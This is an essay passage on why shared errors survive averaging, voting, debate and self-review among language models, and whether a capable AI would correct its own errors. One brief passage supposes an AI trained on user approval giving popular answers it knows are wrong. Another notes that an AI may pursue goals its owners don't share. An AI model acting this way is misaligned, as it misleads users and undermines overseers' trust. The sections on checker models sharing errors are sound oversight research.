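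Several of these problems would not affect a program that reweights its own rules. The rules have no expenses and can be kept permanently, and the program can score them on any event whose outcome it learns, even if no one would take the other side of a bet on it. But slow selection would affect the program just as much, so small errors on questions that are rarely settled, such as the effects of a new technology over decades, could persist indefinitely.

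Accuracy must also earn money, and whether it does depends on how traders bet. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) give an example with three outcomes whose true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market's prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and a forecaster's probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster has a slightly better expected Brier score than the market, but would lose 28% of its wealth on average if it bet by Kelly's rule. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because a Kelly trader's wealth follows the logarithmic score. The market does better on that score because the forecaster gave the most likely outcome only a 4% chance, compared with the market's 10%.

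A forecaster who is less accurate than the market price can also profit. If the price is 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and a forecaster says 0.9, the forecaster gains ten cents on average from each share bought. Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard that converts AI forecasts into bets, on which every AI lost money although several forecast better than the market. Wealth is therefore an unreliable measure of who forecasts well unless traders use something like the betting rule Gu and colleagues propose. For the Brier score, the rule is to buy in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. They prove that it turns a better score into expected profit if the market is liquid enough, so poor betting rules may explain part of the leaderboard's losses.

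### Accurate prices without accurate winners

Prices can become accurate even if the accurate traders lose. In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) imagines an urn with one red ball and one white ball. Each round, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders can see what is in the urn. Each unskilled trader assigns red a fixed probability, and together their beliefs cover every probability from 0 to 1.

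Every unskilled trader is wrong, since the true probability changes with each draw. But if they are all Kelly bettors and start with equal wealth, the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, matches the true probability on every draw. Before the first draw, the average is ½, which is the true probability of red. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white. Wealth moves towards the traders who expected red, and the average rises to ⅔, which is again the true probability.

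In Massari's example the traders are not Kelly bettors, and they save more when they expect higher returns. Each unskilled trader thinks the prices are wrong and expects to profit from them, so as a group they save more than the skilled traders and eventually own almost everything. Most of it goes to those whose fixed belief happens to match the proportion of red at which the urn settles. They were lucky, but their belief is nearly correct by then, because an extra ball changes the proportion by less than a tenth of a percentage point once the urn holds 1,000 balls. Prices therefore become accurate even though the traders who understood the urn have lost their wealth. This requires an unskilled trader for almost every possible proportion, which is a demanding condition for a market or for the rules inside a program.

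Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, show that two traders can be enough if they pay attention to the price. They return to a pessimist who believes 0.4 and an optimist who believes 0.7 when the truth is 0.5, but now each trader's forecast gives 80% of the weight to the market's price and only 20% to their own view. If the pessimist owned nearly everything, the price would be close to 0.4 and the optimist would forecast

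0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46.

That is closer to the truth than 0.4, so the optimist would start winning money back. If the optimist owned nearly everything, the pessimist would forecast 0.64 against a price of 0.7 and would recover in the same way. Neither can drive the other out, and the price keeps returning to about 0.49, where their forecasts are equally accurate. The less weight such traders give to their own views, the closer the price gets to the truth in the long run, provided they don't ignore those views entirely.

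Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that a cautious gambler who stakes only a fifth of what Kelly's rule recommends bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor who gives 80% weight to the price. The price is more accurate than either trader's private view, but this is consistent with the rule that a market cannot beat its best trader, because the traders' forecasts include the price and have improved along with it.

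The method works only if the traders' private views err in opposite directions. If the pessimist believed 0.6 instead of 0.4, both views would be too high, and so would every weighted average of them. The most accurate price they could reach would be 0.6, the less biased trader's own view.

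## Why shared errors survive averaging, voting and debate

Traders' errors partly cancel out in a market price. A developer can seek the same benefit by asking many models the same question, or asking one model many times. The more often the answers are wrong in the same way, the less this helps.

### What a hundred estimates are worth

Suppose 100 engineers estimate the cost of a bridge, and each one's error has a standard deviation of $10 million. If their errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of only $1 million. But if they all rely on the same forecast of steel prices, any error in that forecast affects every estimate by the same amount. Averaging cancels most of the engineers' own errors, since some are too high and others too low, but it cannot reduce the error they share.

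Let s² be the variance of one engineer's error, and r the correlation between the errors of any two engineers. The shared part has variance rs² and the private part has variance (1 − r)s². Averaging n estimates divides the private variance by n, so the error of the mean has variance

s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The mean of m independent estimates would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates,

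m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, the 100 engineers are equivalent to m = 100/50.5 = 1.98 independent ones, and the standard deviation of their average is $7.1 million. Hiring more engineers would hardly help, because m can never exceed 1/r, or 2.

A common bias does not shrink at all. If every engineer forgets the access roads, which cost $5 million, the average is $5 million too low however many engineers there are. With a bias of b, the mean squared error is

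b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n),

and n has no effect on the first term. The correlation r does not reveal a constant bias either, because it measures only how errors vary around their average.

For efficiency, bias matters more than correlation. Anyone who has noticed that these engineers always forget the roads can predict the direction of their error and correct it, whereas perhaps nobody can tell in advance whether the steel forecast is too high or too low.

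Traders who read the same research have correlated errors too, so a market with a million traders may contain far fewer independent opinions. But a single fund that remembers the access roads can trade against everyone else and move the price, so a market does not rely only on averaging.

### Asking the same person twice

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. When the second guess came immediately, averaging improved accuracy about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess would have. When it came three weeks later, the improvement was about a third as much.

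In *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments* (2018), Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem studied 1.2 million observations from guessing competitions with prizes. They found that averaging one person's repeated guesses improved accuracy, and improved it more when there was a delay between guesses. But the average of many guesses from one person was barely better than the average of two guesses from different people. If different people's errors were independent, this would mean that the errors in one person's guesses had a correlation of about one half.

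Starting a new conversation clears a language model's last answer from its context, but the new answer still comes from the same trained network. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of separate samples from one model, and 0.42 between the errors of six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula, any number of samples from that single model would be worth at most 1.25 independent answers.

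### Different models, the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both picked the same wrong option on questions they both missed. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

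Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The agreement among accurate models suggests that progress may not bring more independent opinions, but the questions themselves may also explain it. Accurate models get fewer questions wrong, and the ones they still miss may have an unusually tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

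A test on Colombian law shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 models got the same five questions wrong. One of these was about a government resolution whose text the models had not received, and in two others the right answer was "both" or "none", options that models tend to avoid.

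A majority vote of the 15 models scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help when models fail together. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 0.75, so it would be a sensible choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. Correlated errors still made the vote much less accurate. If 15 models with that average score made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

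Weak models can also outvote a strong one. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models and found that a majority vote did worse, on average, than the best member of the group. The loss was 2 percentage points on a set of easier tests and 10 on a harder set.

On 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A vote gives that model no more weight than the others, whereas a confident trader can place a larger bet. But it is hard to know which model to trust on a given question. Chen tried four programs that selected a model based on the question, and the best achieved only 9% of the gain that perfect choices would have produced, which could easily be luck. Those programs had no information about how confident each model was in its answer, so a betting scheme might do better.

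### Nine models, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (A family is a line of related models, usually from one company.) The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth

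9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Models from different families were almost as correlated as models from the same family, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families.

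Kohli measured how ambiguous the sentences were by how much the 100 people disagreed, and found that ambiguity explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on this test. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

A panel can be useful even if it is equivalent to only a few independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) combines 21 configurations of model and prompt to judge labels for e-commerce data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed every individual member. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt.

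### What correlations between pairs leave out

The effective number depends only on how errors coincide in pairs of models, but the result of a vote depends on how they coincide in the whole group. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, answer four questions in one of two ways:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | All wrong | All right |
| Question 2 | Only X wrong | Only X right |
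| Question 3 | Only Y wrong | Only Y right |
| Question 4 | Only Z wrong | Only Z right |
| Majority vote | 3 of 4 right | 1 of 4 right |

In both cases, each model gets two of the four questions wrong, and any two models are both wrong on exactly one. Independent errors would overlap just as often, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. Yet the vote is right on three questions in the first case and only one in the second.

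Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often three or more models all fail together. A voting scheme that picks one of the models' answers must be wrong whenever all of them are wrong, so if this happens at a rate β, the scheme's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. When Chen gave 67 models 330 maths problems, all 67 failed on 17 of them, so β was 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%. The best single model scored 83.6%, while choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have scored 94.8%.

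Multiple-choice tests can hide such failures, because with dozens of models at least one usually guesses right. Chen put 79 science questions to the models with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, there were ten questions that no model answered correctly. The 98.4% figure from the Colombian test therefore probably overstates how often at least one model had the relevant knowledge.

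Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how much error would remain with an unlimited number of models. They consider true-or-false questions and assume that each model's chance of error depends on a difficulty that all the models share, plus some noise of its own. If every model has accuracy α and their underlying scores have correlation ρ, even the best way of combining their answers errs with probability

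Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, this is about 12%. Adding models can reduce the error from 20% to 12% but no further, because on the hardest 12% of questions most of the models are wrong. The exact figure is only a rough guide, since Chen found that models of this kind underestimate how often everyone fails.

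### Checking one model with another

Developers often use one model to check another's output, and choosing a checker from a different family seems prudent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

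p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both will then accept 4.2% of false claims. Replacing one with a checker from another model family that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. But if the new checker accepts 15% of false claims, the joint rate is 4.3%, which is no better than with the original pair.

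Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers to read the internal activity of 15 models, and measured those two correlations within and between families. Pairing models across families changed the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The accuracy of the two models mattered at least as much as the difference between them.

Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, each must have made a mistake. The German bonds with different prices in London and Frankfurt gave arbitrageurs the same kind of evidence. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, neither contradicts itself or the other, so their answers look just like agreement on the truth.

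### When more samples help

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ. Suppose it gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If it answers enough times, a vote among its answers will almost always pick the right one. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that this works whenever the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is well below one half.

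Voting removes the randomness of individual samples and leaves the model's most common answer, so it cannot correct the model when that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Choi and colleagues compared single answers with votes among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Voting raised accuracy from 81% to 99% on arithmetic, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% on questions about professional medicine. A likely reason is that the copies make different mistakes in arithmetic, whereas a medical fact the model has not learned is missing from all of them.

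Mixing models works best when they are about equally good and fail on different questions. In Chen's experiment with models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three samples from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. If a program can check the answers, as with many coding problems, a developer needs only one right answer among many, not a vote. Disagreement is also a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous, but on only 63.1% of the others.

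A developer could also imitate the variety of information among traders by giving each copy of a model different documents to read. Errors caused by missing information would then be less correlated, though the copies would still share any tendency to misread the documents.

### Debate among copies

Debate between copies of a model combines several answers, as voting does, but it also lets each copy see the others' answers and change its own. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects and concluded that voting accounts for most of the benefit.

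Their mathematical argument resembles the urn in Massari's example, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. Suppose each copy of the AI starts with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, and answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. Five copies answer, and each then adds a ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so each copy ends up with six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%.

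Luck can change the outcome of a particular debate. If all five first answers are right, each copy's chance of being right rises to 80%, and if only one is right, it falls to 40%. But the average over many debates stays at 60%. Each copy's chance of being right is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.

Debate can even make a final vote less reliable. In this example, a majority of the five copies is right 68% of the time before the debate and 67% after one round. The copies have now all seen the same answers, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together.

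The proof assumes that a copy counts the answers it sees and ignores the reasons given for them, so right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. It also assumes that the copies it listens to believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as it does, which is reasonable for identical copies. One objection to the first assumption is that debaters do exchange reasons. One copy might point out another's arithmetic slip, and a sound argument might persuade more copies than an unsound one.

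To test how much such an advantage would help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to make any copy that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. So debate can work if copies are more reluctant to abandon right answers than wrong ones. Without the answer key, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that these models had little ability to tell good arguments from bad.

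Across seven benchmarks, the small Qwen model averaged 72% on its own, 77% with a vote among five copies and 74% with the best form of debate. On arithmetic, two rounds of debate in which every copy saw every other copy's answer scored 76%, while a simple vote scored 99%. Debate improved when Choi and colleagues encouraged copies to keep or adopt the majority's answer, but its average was still below that of a simple vote.

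Debate did slightly better than voting on some tests. When the copies answered medical questions in assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84% and voting 82%. Debate had no clear advantage on two benchmarks with a larger Qwen model, but that model is still far weaker than today's best. The theorem does not rule out that a more capable model would recognise sound arguments more reliably, whether they come from a copy or from reviewing its own answer.

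### Markets of language models

Trading gives copies a financial reason to look for errors, but they can only profit from errors they notice. If every trader is a copy of a model that values a $50 share at $60, the price will settle near $60, however many copies there are. (Identical Go programs have a similar problem when they train against each other, since an attack that neither of them tries goes unpunished.)

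Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, created markets in which 20 copies of one model traded shares for 30 rounds. Each round, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. The experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. A share was worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend of 0.7 equalled the interest on 14 in cash.

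Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the price close to 14, with a typical error of about 0.7 (a mean squared error of 0.54). The typical error was about 5 for GPT-3.5 and about 21 for human traders. Copies of GPT-3.5 pushed the price steadily up, while copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro let it fall well below 14 before it recovered. Any copy that had worked out the true value could have profited by trading against the rest.

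These are old models, and all of them priced the share better than people did. But the good prices are not evidence that trading corrected anything, because the instructions contained everything needed to calculate 14, and a model could have done that without a market.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in an experiment where six copies forecast a price over 50 rounds. The copies did not trade. A formula set the price from their average forecast, the dividend of 3 and the interest rate of 5%:

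price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The true value was 60, and the copies earned more the more accurately they forecast the price. If all six kept forecasting 100, the price would be 98.1, so they would seem nearly right. If one forecast 60 instead, the price would be 91.7. That copy would miss by about 32 and the others by about 8.

Three models kept the price at or very near 60. Five produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds, and the other seven made smaller but systematic errors. For 14 of the 15 models, either every run produced a bubble or none did. The outcome depended on the model the copies shared, and small differences between their forecasts did not change it.

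More reasoning did not always help. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles when it reasoned before answering, but not when the researchers turned its reasoning off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that weak models cannot project an accelerating trend, the strongest models calculate the true value, and models in between can project the trend but cannot calculate the value.

Mixing different models did not reliably remove the error. Only two of six models produced bubbles when each traded among its own copies, but a market combining all six produced bubbles in about half of 50 runs. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that each mixed six models, and one of the three markets produced a bubble. The mean squared error in these mixed markets was 5.86, lower than the average for the six single-model markets but higher than in four of them.

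Saxena and colleagues also put one copy of Gemini-3-Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini first forecast 60, but it earned poorly, so it began to predict what the others would forecast. It then earned more than they did and made the price swings sharper. In a real market, it might have profited by selling the overpriced share short. Here it could earn money only by predicting the price, so it did better by following the others' error than by opposing it.

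In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), Ouyang and Sui had language models trade in a simulated auction where their trades moved the price. The models predicted that recent price movements would continue, and bubbles formed as they had in classic experiments with people. An excess of buyers over sellers helped predict later prices, so the market was not efficient relative to an observer who could see the orders. Rewording the traders' instructions made the bubbles larger or smaller. A developer who knows about an error may therefore be able to reduce it in every copy at once, but trading among the copies cannot reduce it unless at least one copy stops making it.

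## The argument that a capable system would correct its own errors

Trading among copies of a model won't remove an error that every copy makes. A single reasoner might still notice the error and correct it without a rival. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to do this. His hydrogen example in Arbital depends on the idea that any reasoning that lets a person predict the machine's error "should also be accessible to the superintelligence", which can apply the correction before it answers.

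A commenter on the Arbital entry turned this into a short proof with two assumptions:

- The AI does not knowingly keep a bias, because it corrects any bias it finds.
- The AI predicts the remaining errors in its own estimates better than people can.

Suppose a person could predict one of those remaining errors. The AI could predict it too, so it would know about the bias and would already have corrected it. Therefore no predictable error can remain, and the AI is efficient.

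The commenter treats the claim about predicting errors as true of a superintelligence by definition. This makes the claim easy to prove, but someone still has to check whether a particular machine fits the definition.

Probability theory gives an exact version of the argument. Let J be everything the AI knows, and suppose its estimate a is the best that J allows, so that a = E[X | J]. If everything the observer knows (I) is also part of J, then

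E[X − a | I] = E[ E[X − a | J] | I ] = 0.

The inner expectation, which is the AI's expectation of its own error, is zero because the AI has already used everything it knows. The outer expectation is an average of these zeros, so it is also zero. The argument holds without competition, provided the AI knows everything the observer knows and draws the right conclusions from all of it.

### Why being more accurate is not enough

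Suppose an AI and an engineer make independent, unbiased estimates of the cost of a bridge. The AI's error has a standard deviation of $1 million and the engineer's has one of $3 million. The AI estimates $50 million and the engineer estimates $60 million. If nothing else is known about the cost, the best combined estimate gives the AI's figure 90% of the weight and the engineer's 10%, for a total of $51 million. Anyone who has seen both estimates should therefore expect the AI's to be $1 million too low. The AI is three times as accurate as the engineer, but its estimate is not efficient relative to someone who also knows the engineer's figure.

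The engineer could tell the AI, which would then raise its estimate to $51 million. That is a good reply, and a capable AI should probably ask people what they know. But the correction would then depend on somebody speaking up, much as correcting a share price depends on somebody trading.

An AI can also be better than people at predicting its own errors in general but worse at it for one type of question. If it always underestimates the cost of tunnels, a tunnel engineer who has noticed can predict that error, however good the AI is with bridges. This only works if people can recognise the exception, because a person who beats the AI on a random 5% of questions, without knowing which, can't use that to predict its errors. In *Hollywood Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such exceptions even in markets, and say that some of their friends made money by working out what COVID lockdowns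 would do to share prices before other traders did.

More data will not correct an AI that cannot represent the truth. According to Arbital, an efficient AI must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people or institutions use. If people sometimes consider a true hypothesis that the AI cannot, they can predict better than it does. The forecasting program whose rules all gave an event a probability of at least 0.6 could not represent the true probability, which was 0.5.

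Even an AI that has every relevant fact and hypothesis may fail to use them when it answers, because checking takes computing time. A system that answers a million questions a day cannot search each answer for every mistake anyone might think of, whereas a critic can pick one answer and work on it for a week. If the developer stops checking once another check costs more than it is likely to save, some errors will remain, as they do in Grossman and Stiglitz's market. The AI isn't knowingly biased in such cases, because it never checked for those errors. A fast enough machine could presumably run every check that an unaided person could, but it is less clear that it could stay ahead of a critic who runs the same machine a thousand times longer on a single question.

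### What happens when language models review their answers

Reviewing an answer can make it worse. If a model starts with accuracy p, fixes a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of its right ones, its accuracy improves only if

(1 − p)f > ps.

It is hard for a good model to raise its accuracy by correcting its own answers. A model that starts at 95.5% accuracy must be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

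*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models improved their answers when asked to look for problems in them and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%, probably because the wrong options looked relevant and the request to find problems pushed the model towards one of them. The models did much better when the researchers used the answer key to stop each review as soon as an answer was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics test then rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, so it could often produce a better answer on another attempt, even though it could not identify which answers needed one.

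Some apparent successes of self-correction had other causes. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model's score on a constrained writing task rose after it reviewed its work, but the request for a review contained instructions that the original request lacked. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the original request, the model scored 81.8 before any review, and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that reviewing raised the score of a model called Hy3 by 27.5 percentage points on a test of general knowledge, but the answer never changed when both the first and revised outputs contained a readable one. The entire gain came from outputs that had at first lacked a readable answer, plausibly because the model had run out of space.

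Stronger models do not necessarily fix a larger share of their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest of the three models answered 94% correctly and fixed only 16.7%. The stronger model's mistakes were presumably harder to fix. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, the stronger one would still be much more accurate after self-correction, with errors on about 5% of the questions compared with 25% for GPT-3.5.

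Results for recent models are better but uneven. In *SIRIS* (2026), models had to decide whether a simulator's faults mattered enough to overturn its recommendations. When the models reviewed their decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong ones and spoiled 10 right ones, a net gain of 21. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15, a net gain of only 2.

Another result from SIRIS is closer to what Yudkowsky's argument requires. Some models had trusted the simulator too much and others too little, and reviewing made twelve of the thirteen more balanced. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, improved mainly by restoring sound recommendations it had first rejected. An observer who knew which way a model leaned could have predicted the kind of mistake it would tend to make, and the review made those mistakes somewhat less predictable without outside correction.

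### Whether models can see their own mistakes

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested the difference between having the knowledge to correct an error and using it. He placed the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If a model recovers from 80% of the mistakes in users' messages but only 20% of the same mistakes in its own replies, its "blind spot" is

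1 − 20/80 = 75%.

The average blind spot for 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 12% to 87%. The models evidently could correct these errors but usually didn't. In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that depended on whether the mistake was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting that activity towards the pattern for users' messages made the models correct more of their own mistakes. Adding "Wait" barely changed the pattern, so it must work in some other way.

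Tsui had planted these mistakes. When he took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. He treats this as a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, in which case a reminder to check would not have helped.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found more reliable self-correction in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They altered steps in models' reasoning, and a range of models, including some without training in long reasoning, robustly corrected the errors as they continued. The timing may explain part of the difference from Tsui's results, because a model that is still working can run into a contradiction but is less likely to continue once it has stated a final answer.

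*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) suggests why a model's natural errors are so much harder for it to catch than planted ones. It measured how well a model could tell right answers from wrong ones using d′, an index that is zero for guessing and rises as the model gets better at telling them apart. The model's d′ was 1.78 for its own wrong answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers that the researchers supplied, and 5.08 for unrelated ones. The model also leaned strongly towards approving its own answers. Together, these results imply that it approved about 60% of its own wrong answers.

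The study attributes the difference to how plausible the answers were, as well as to who wrote them. A model usually gives the answer that seems most plausible to it, so its own mistakes are the ones it is most likely to miss when checking. This is a problem for the claim that an AI predicts its remaining errors better than people do. The errors that remain after checking are the ones the checker missed, and an observer with different weaknesses may find some of them obvious.

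A model may miss its own errors because it has a blind spot for them or because they are hard for any model to find, and these explanations are difficult to separate. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which asked models to check solutions to advanced mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions, more than with its own, so Gemini's mistakes may simply have been harder to find. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, adjusted for how readily other models accepted each model's mistakes. All six models still accepted their own wrong answers more often than the adjustment would predict. Shared gaps in knowledge or a preference for a familiar style of answer could explain this.

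A checker that learned from the same flawed material as the system it checks can have exactly the same fault. *M-GATE* (2026) found that most models translated well between widely used languages but did little better than chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical. They missed real errors more often than they raised false alarms, perhaps because the same errors are common in the text they learned from. Asking such a model to proofread its own writing won't help much. An educated native speaker would catch many of the mistakes and could predict that the model would miss them.

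### Training a model to correct itself

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use in training. People usually show a model finished answers, with the false starts removed. In five common sets of such examples, the median number of phrases like "Wait" or "Hold on" was zero. In two large sets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170.

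He then trained a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, which cut its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors. It seems to have needed fairly little data to learn a habit of going back over its work. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Self-correction has limits. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible failure, such as a contradiction, from those prompted only by doubt. Reasoning models consistently corrected themselves out of doubt alone, but ordinary models almost never did. Ordinary models are therefore likely to miss mistakes that produce no contradiction. *FoE* (2026) found that even in reasoning models, reflection removed only an extremely small part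 of the errors. Sometimes a model announced a correction and changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic.

Developers can also train checking as a separate skill. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models to predict what a program would output, then used the predictions to choose among candidate programs. In some tests, this worked almost as well as running the programs. For a small model, one copy trained to write programs and another trained to check them did better than a single copy trained to do both. This is mildly encouraging for a system without competitors, because one developer can supply both copies and the checker doesn't have to be a rival with a stake in the result.

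A model's skill at checking its answers doesn't always carry over to other models or questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a model's check of its own answer often predicted whether the answer was right better than the probability the model had given it, but the benefit varied between model families. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models to check their factual answers using checks they had written themselves. Checks written by a model from another family did not reliably teach them when to decline to answer. The researchers suspect that each family represents its own uncertainty differently, so a developer may not be able to transfer good judgement about errors from a better-calibrated model.

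### A system far above present ones

Yudkowsky can fairly say that he was not talking about models like these. He concedes on Arbital that instrumentally efficient agents were then unknown outside very limited domains, and his hydrogen example concerns a machine far more capable than any person. Greater ability should weaken most of the objections, because such a machine would know more than its observers, consider more hypotheses and find checking easier, and it could ask people for anything it was missing.

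The experiments test whether models fix their errors, but efficiency depends on whether an observer can predict those errors. A model that leaves 5% of its answers wrong could still be efficient relative to a user who doesn't know which answers are wrong or in what direction.

But if the argument covers only machines far more capable than people, someone deciding whether to trust a particular AI has to know whether it qualifies. General ability is not enough to show this, since amateurs have beaten Go programs far stronger than any human player after finding a flaw to exploit. The relevant ability is predicting one's own errors, which can lag well behind producing good answers, as it did for the models that could translate but could not judge grammar.

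An AI also might not correct every bias it knows of, and this is more likely in what it tells people than in what it believes. If its training rewards answers that users like, it could give a popular answer even when it has the information to correct it. An observer who knew which answers were popular could then predict the error.

The argument therefore shows that competition is unnecessary in a domain if the AI predicts its own errors at least as well as an observer does on every kind of question there, and corrects the errors it finds, because the observer then cannot predict its errors. Whether an AI meets the first condition is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between domains and between observers. Calling the AI a superintelligence and relying on the definition for the answer assumes that it meets the condition without testing whether it does.

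### Whether anyone needs full efficiency

Yudkowsky claimed that companies are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. A commenter replied that this might be true under some definitions, but that hardly any argument about superintelligence requires efficiency and the claim has little bearing on why people compare companies with AI. A company or a machine can pursue goals that its owners or the public don't share without being smarter than people in every way.

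On this view, when AI passes people in the last remaining skill, the main change is that people find it harder to contribute anything useful. The commenter thought that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and was willing to assume, as a first step, that an AI is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate.

A chess program can win nearly every game against people and still occasionally make a kind of move that an expert correctly predicts will be a mistake. The reply therefore goes too far when it claims that an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant because it could not even play superhuman chess.

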